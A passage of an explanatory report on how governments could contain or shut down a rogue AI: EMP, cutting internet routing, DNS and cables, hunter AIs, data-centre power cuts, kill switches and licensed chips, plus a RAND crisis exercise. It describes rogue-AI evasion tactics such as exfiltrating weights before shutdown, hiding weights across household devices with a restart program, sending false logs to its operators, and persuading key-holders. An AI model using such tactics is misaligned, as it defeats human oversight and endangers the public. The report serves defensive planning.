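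Even if the pulses worked, they would have to hurt the AI more than they hurt people. The tenth of the land with the most computers probably also has most of the world's people, power grids and hospitals. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than people who had lost electricity and telephones.

Other nuclear powers, even friendly ones, might also retaliate in kind, because warheads exploding above their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could try to explain its intentions beforehand, but governments that trusted the explanation could switch off their own data centres instead. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option.

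### Shutting down the internet

Cutting off the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together, but it would not remove existing copies. Vermeer considers targeting the system that routes traffic, the system that looks up domain names, and the physical connections.

The internet joins many thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours use these announcements to choose routes. A few large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, connect the other networks across the world. If these providers all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable.

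The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Other networks would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

A government could instead attack the certificates that some networks use to check whether an announcement is genuine. Five regional registries are at the root of this system, so the government would have fewer organisations to control. But the attack wouldn't affect networks that don't check the certificates, and few check them thoroughly. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants had even reviewed or tested the strictest version of the system.

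The domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer expects most lookups to keep working for about a day after the root servers are shut down, because many other servers keep copies of the information.

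An AI can also manage without domain names by using numerical addresses directly. A million addresses in the still common IPv4 format take up only four megabytes, so each copy could store the locations of many others. Shutting down the root servers might therefore inconvenience people far more than the AI.

Disconnecting cables would be more thorough. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the internet traffic between continents, but more than 600 exist or are planned. Networks also exchange traffic at more than 1,000 internet exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and would still leave satellites and private links between companies working. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

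A partial shutdown could still slow the spread of a large model. Sending 5 terabytes of weights takes about 11 hours at one gigabit per second but 46 days at 10 megabits per second. Slower copying would lower the growth rate in the earlier model of growth and removal, perhaps enough for ordinary takedowns to catch up. A partial shutdown would be less effective against a 100-gigabyte model, which could still move in about 22 hours at the lower speed. It would do almost nothing to stop existing copies from exchanging short messages.

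Shutting down the internet would also hinder takedowns, because police and hosting companies use it to find and remove copies of the AI. It would disrupt payments, public safety, factories and military operations. People would have to eradicate the AI by some other means and coordinate that work without the internet.

### AI tools sent against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release AI programs that spread to the machines a rogue AI is using. These programs would be narrow tools with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. Vermeer describes two types, neither of which exists yet.

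Edward Geist, also of RAND, suggested "digital vermin", programs that would compete with the AI for computing power. They would copy themselves from machine to machine and fill each one with useless calculations, much as some malware uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. To survive, they would have to adapt to new machines and to the AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally, they would have an off-switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might discover it and turn them off early.

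A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It might have more computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal what it used. But it would have to be very good at breaking into computers and outwitting an adaptable opponent, while still obeying people. Vermeer suspects that the restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose.

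If people loosened those restrictions, they might end up with two rogue AIs. Even a tool that kept to its task could do a lot of damage. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms exploited. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposedly helping. Digital vermin would be much harder to predict than a simple program like Welchia because they would have to modify themselves.

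Vermeer thinks AI hunters are more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, with electromagnetic pulse as the last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers to contain the AI first and send in the hunters afterwards, because hunters cannot immediately cut off the power and networks the AI needs. Hunters sent first must chase an AI that can still spread, but hunters sent after a network shutdown may be unable to reach the machines they have to clean.

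### Cutting off a single data centre

Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as disconnecting part of a network or cutting the power to particular data centres, because they don't have global reach. But according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Vermeer considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and thinks local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The July 2026 intrusion supports this, since OpenAI could stop its agents on its own hardware.

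Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, examine what American authorities could do if the company in charge did not act. They arrange the possible responses in order, with the least precise and most costly last:

| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or operator | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
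| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it in time |
| Order companies to cut its network connections | Internet providers, exchanges and the data centre | The order misses one connection |
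| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a company adapts a leading model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so nothing looks wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. Somebody outside the company would have to discover the problem and get the data centre to act.

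If the data centre refused, the authorities would probably have to go to court, since Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Even then, cutting grid power might not stop the machines. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

The US government has relied on this backup power. In July 2026 the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, leaving more grid electricity for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an order in October let a power distributor direct large customers to their backup supplies if necessary. Both measures depend on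 data centres being able to run without the grid. To stop an AI, somebody would also have to turn off the generators and batteries, which requires access to the site.

Cutting the network before the power would prevent an AI from sending out its weights before it is shut down. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it could send 5 terabytes of weights in a little over an hour, much less time than a court would probably need. A model this large has few other places to run, but a small one could move to an ordinary rented machine, or might already have done so. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order.

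Local measures are therefore enough only if somebody knows where every working copy is and can disconnect them all before any copy escapes. Better records would help locate the copies. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that requiring disclosures linked to energy infrastructure would make the largest AI deployments harder to hide. Such disclosures would do little to reveal a small model in an office.

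A shutdown also requires someone willing to carry it out. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a simple kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps competitors. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or stop them, but this ability would not help with copies running elsewhere.

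### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Before choosing any of these measures, a government has to decide what it is dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which tested how people might make that decision. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with 50 participants in all, including current and former US officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

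The exercise began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. The participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were still spreading, and had begun to take over factories.

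The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could make the right response impossible.

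Reliable attribution may take too long in a crisis. Attribution took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, even with the developer's help. A runaway AI might have no developer to help, and several governments might suspect one another in the meantime.

The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a way to shut down only selected systems, but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the many companies that owned them.

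In the second half, participants' ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China set up before the crisis. In one run, participants noted that the AI had probably compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need another secure way to talk.

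These findings are about how officials might reason, not about which measures would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the AI had already spread widely by the second half, which partly explains why many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND also made small changes between runs. But all four groups ran into the problem of attribution, which doesn't depend on the AI being unusually powerful.

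### Whether preparation could keep containment possible

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world, so prevention is essential. The paper also recommends planning with other countries, because many coordinated local shutdowns might work better than one drastic act by the United States. Little of this planning seems to exist. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for analysing and responding to such incidents.

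Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, is more hopeful about preparation and divides responses into three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre. The next restricts networks, groups of data centres or robots, and the most severe shuts down power and production over a wide area. A government should move to a more severe class only if the incident threatens at least as much harm as the response would cause.

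Defenders must also remove the AI before turning everything back on. A contained AI might hide its weights in pieces across many household devices and leave a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people relax their controls. If defenders cannot find those pieces, they may have to replace the equipment or leave some networks off indefinitely. A shutdown might therefore be of little use if society can bear it for only two days and the search takes two months.

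Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of preparation. One keeps essential controls out of an AI's reach. Robots, for example, could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from people, and power stations could have physical off-switches that no software can override. The other makes shutdowns less harmful, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. Leaders might then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI that expected this might be less likely to attempt a takeover.

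The same principle could apply to AI chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only with a valid licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that each data-centre chip could need a fresh signal every minute. Authorities could then stop every copy of an AI on such chips by withholding the signal, without having to find each one. This wouldn't affect chips already in use that lack the feature, and anyone who stole the authorities' keys could keep an AI running or switch off everybody else's.

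In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that safeguards of this kind might hold back even a superintelligence, because it can't perform unlimited calculations or break the laws of physics. For example, it can't decode a message protected by a truly random key that is as long as the message, used only once and kept secret. It could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve important actions, though they don't promise perfect protection.

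Shared approval reduces the risk that an AI succeeds by persuasion, but doesn't eliminate it. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. But if it can try this at 1,000 similar sites, its chance of succeeding at least once is above 99.9%. The decisions also may not be independent, because one convincing false emergency could persuade all three people.

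Critics of this approach note that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian machines that had no connection to the internet. Protecting power plants, weapons, water supplies, vehicles and laboratories all over the world could take years, and a fast-improving AI might not leave that much time. It might also invent ways to do harm that nobody had thought to guard against.

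These are strong objections to relying on preparation against a superintelligence, which might need only one gap. They are weaker for the AIs people have had to deal with so far, which need particular machines and make mistakes. Delaying those AIs by a few hours may give someone enough time to find and disconnect them. But Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect an AI or confirm that it is out of control, and without that, a government might shut down the wrong systems or act too late.

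Emergency switches also create risks. Gruetzemacher wants automatic switches to disconnect the system if somebody tampers with them. This would prevent an AI from keeping the system on by disabling a switch, but it would let an attacker cause a blackout by damaging one. Food reserves, manual controls for water and power, and communications that work without the internet don't have this drawback. They would also be useful after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify paying for them even if it thought a rogue AI unlikely.
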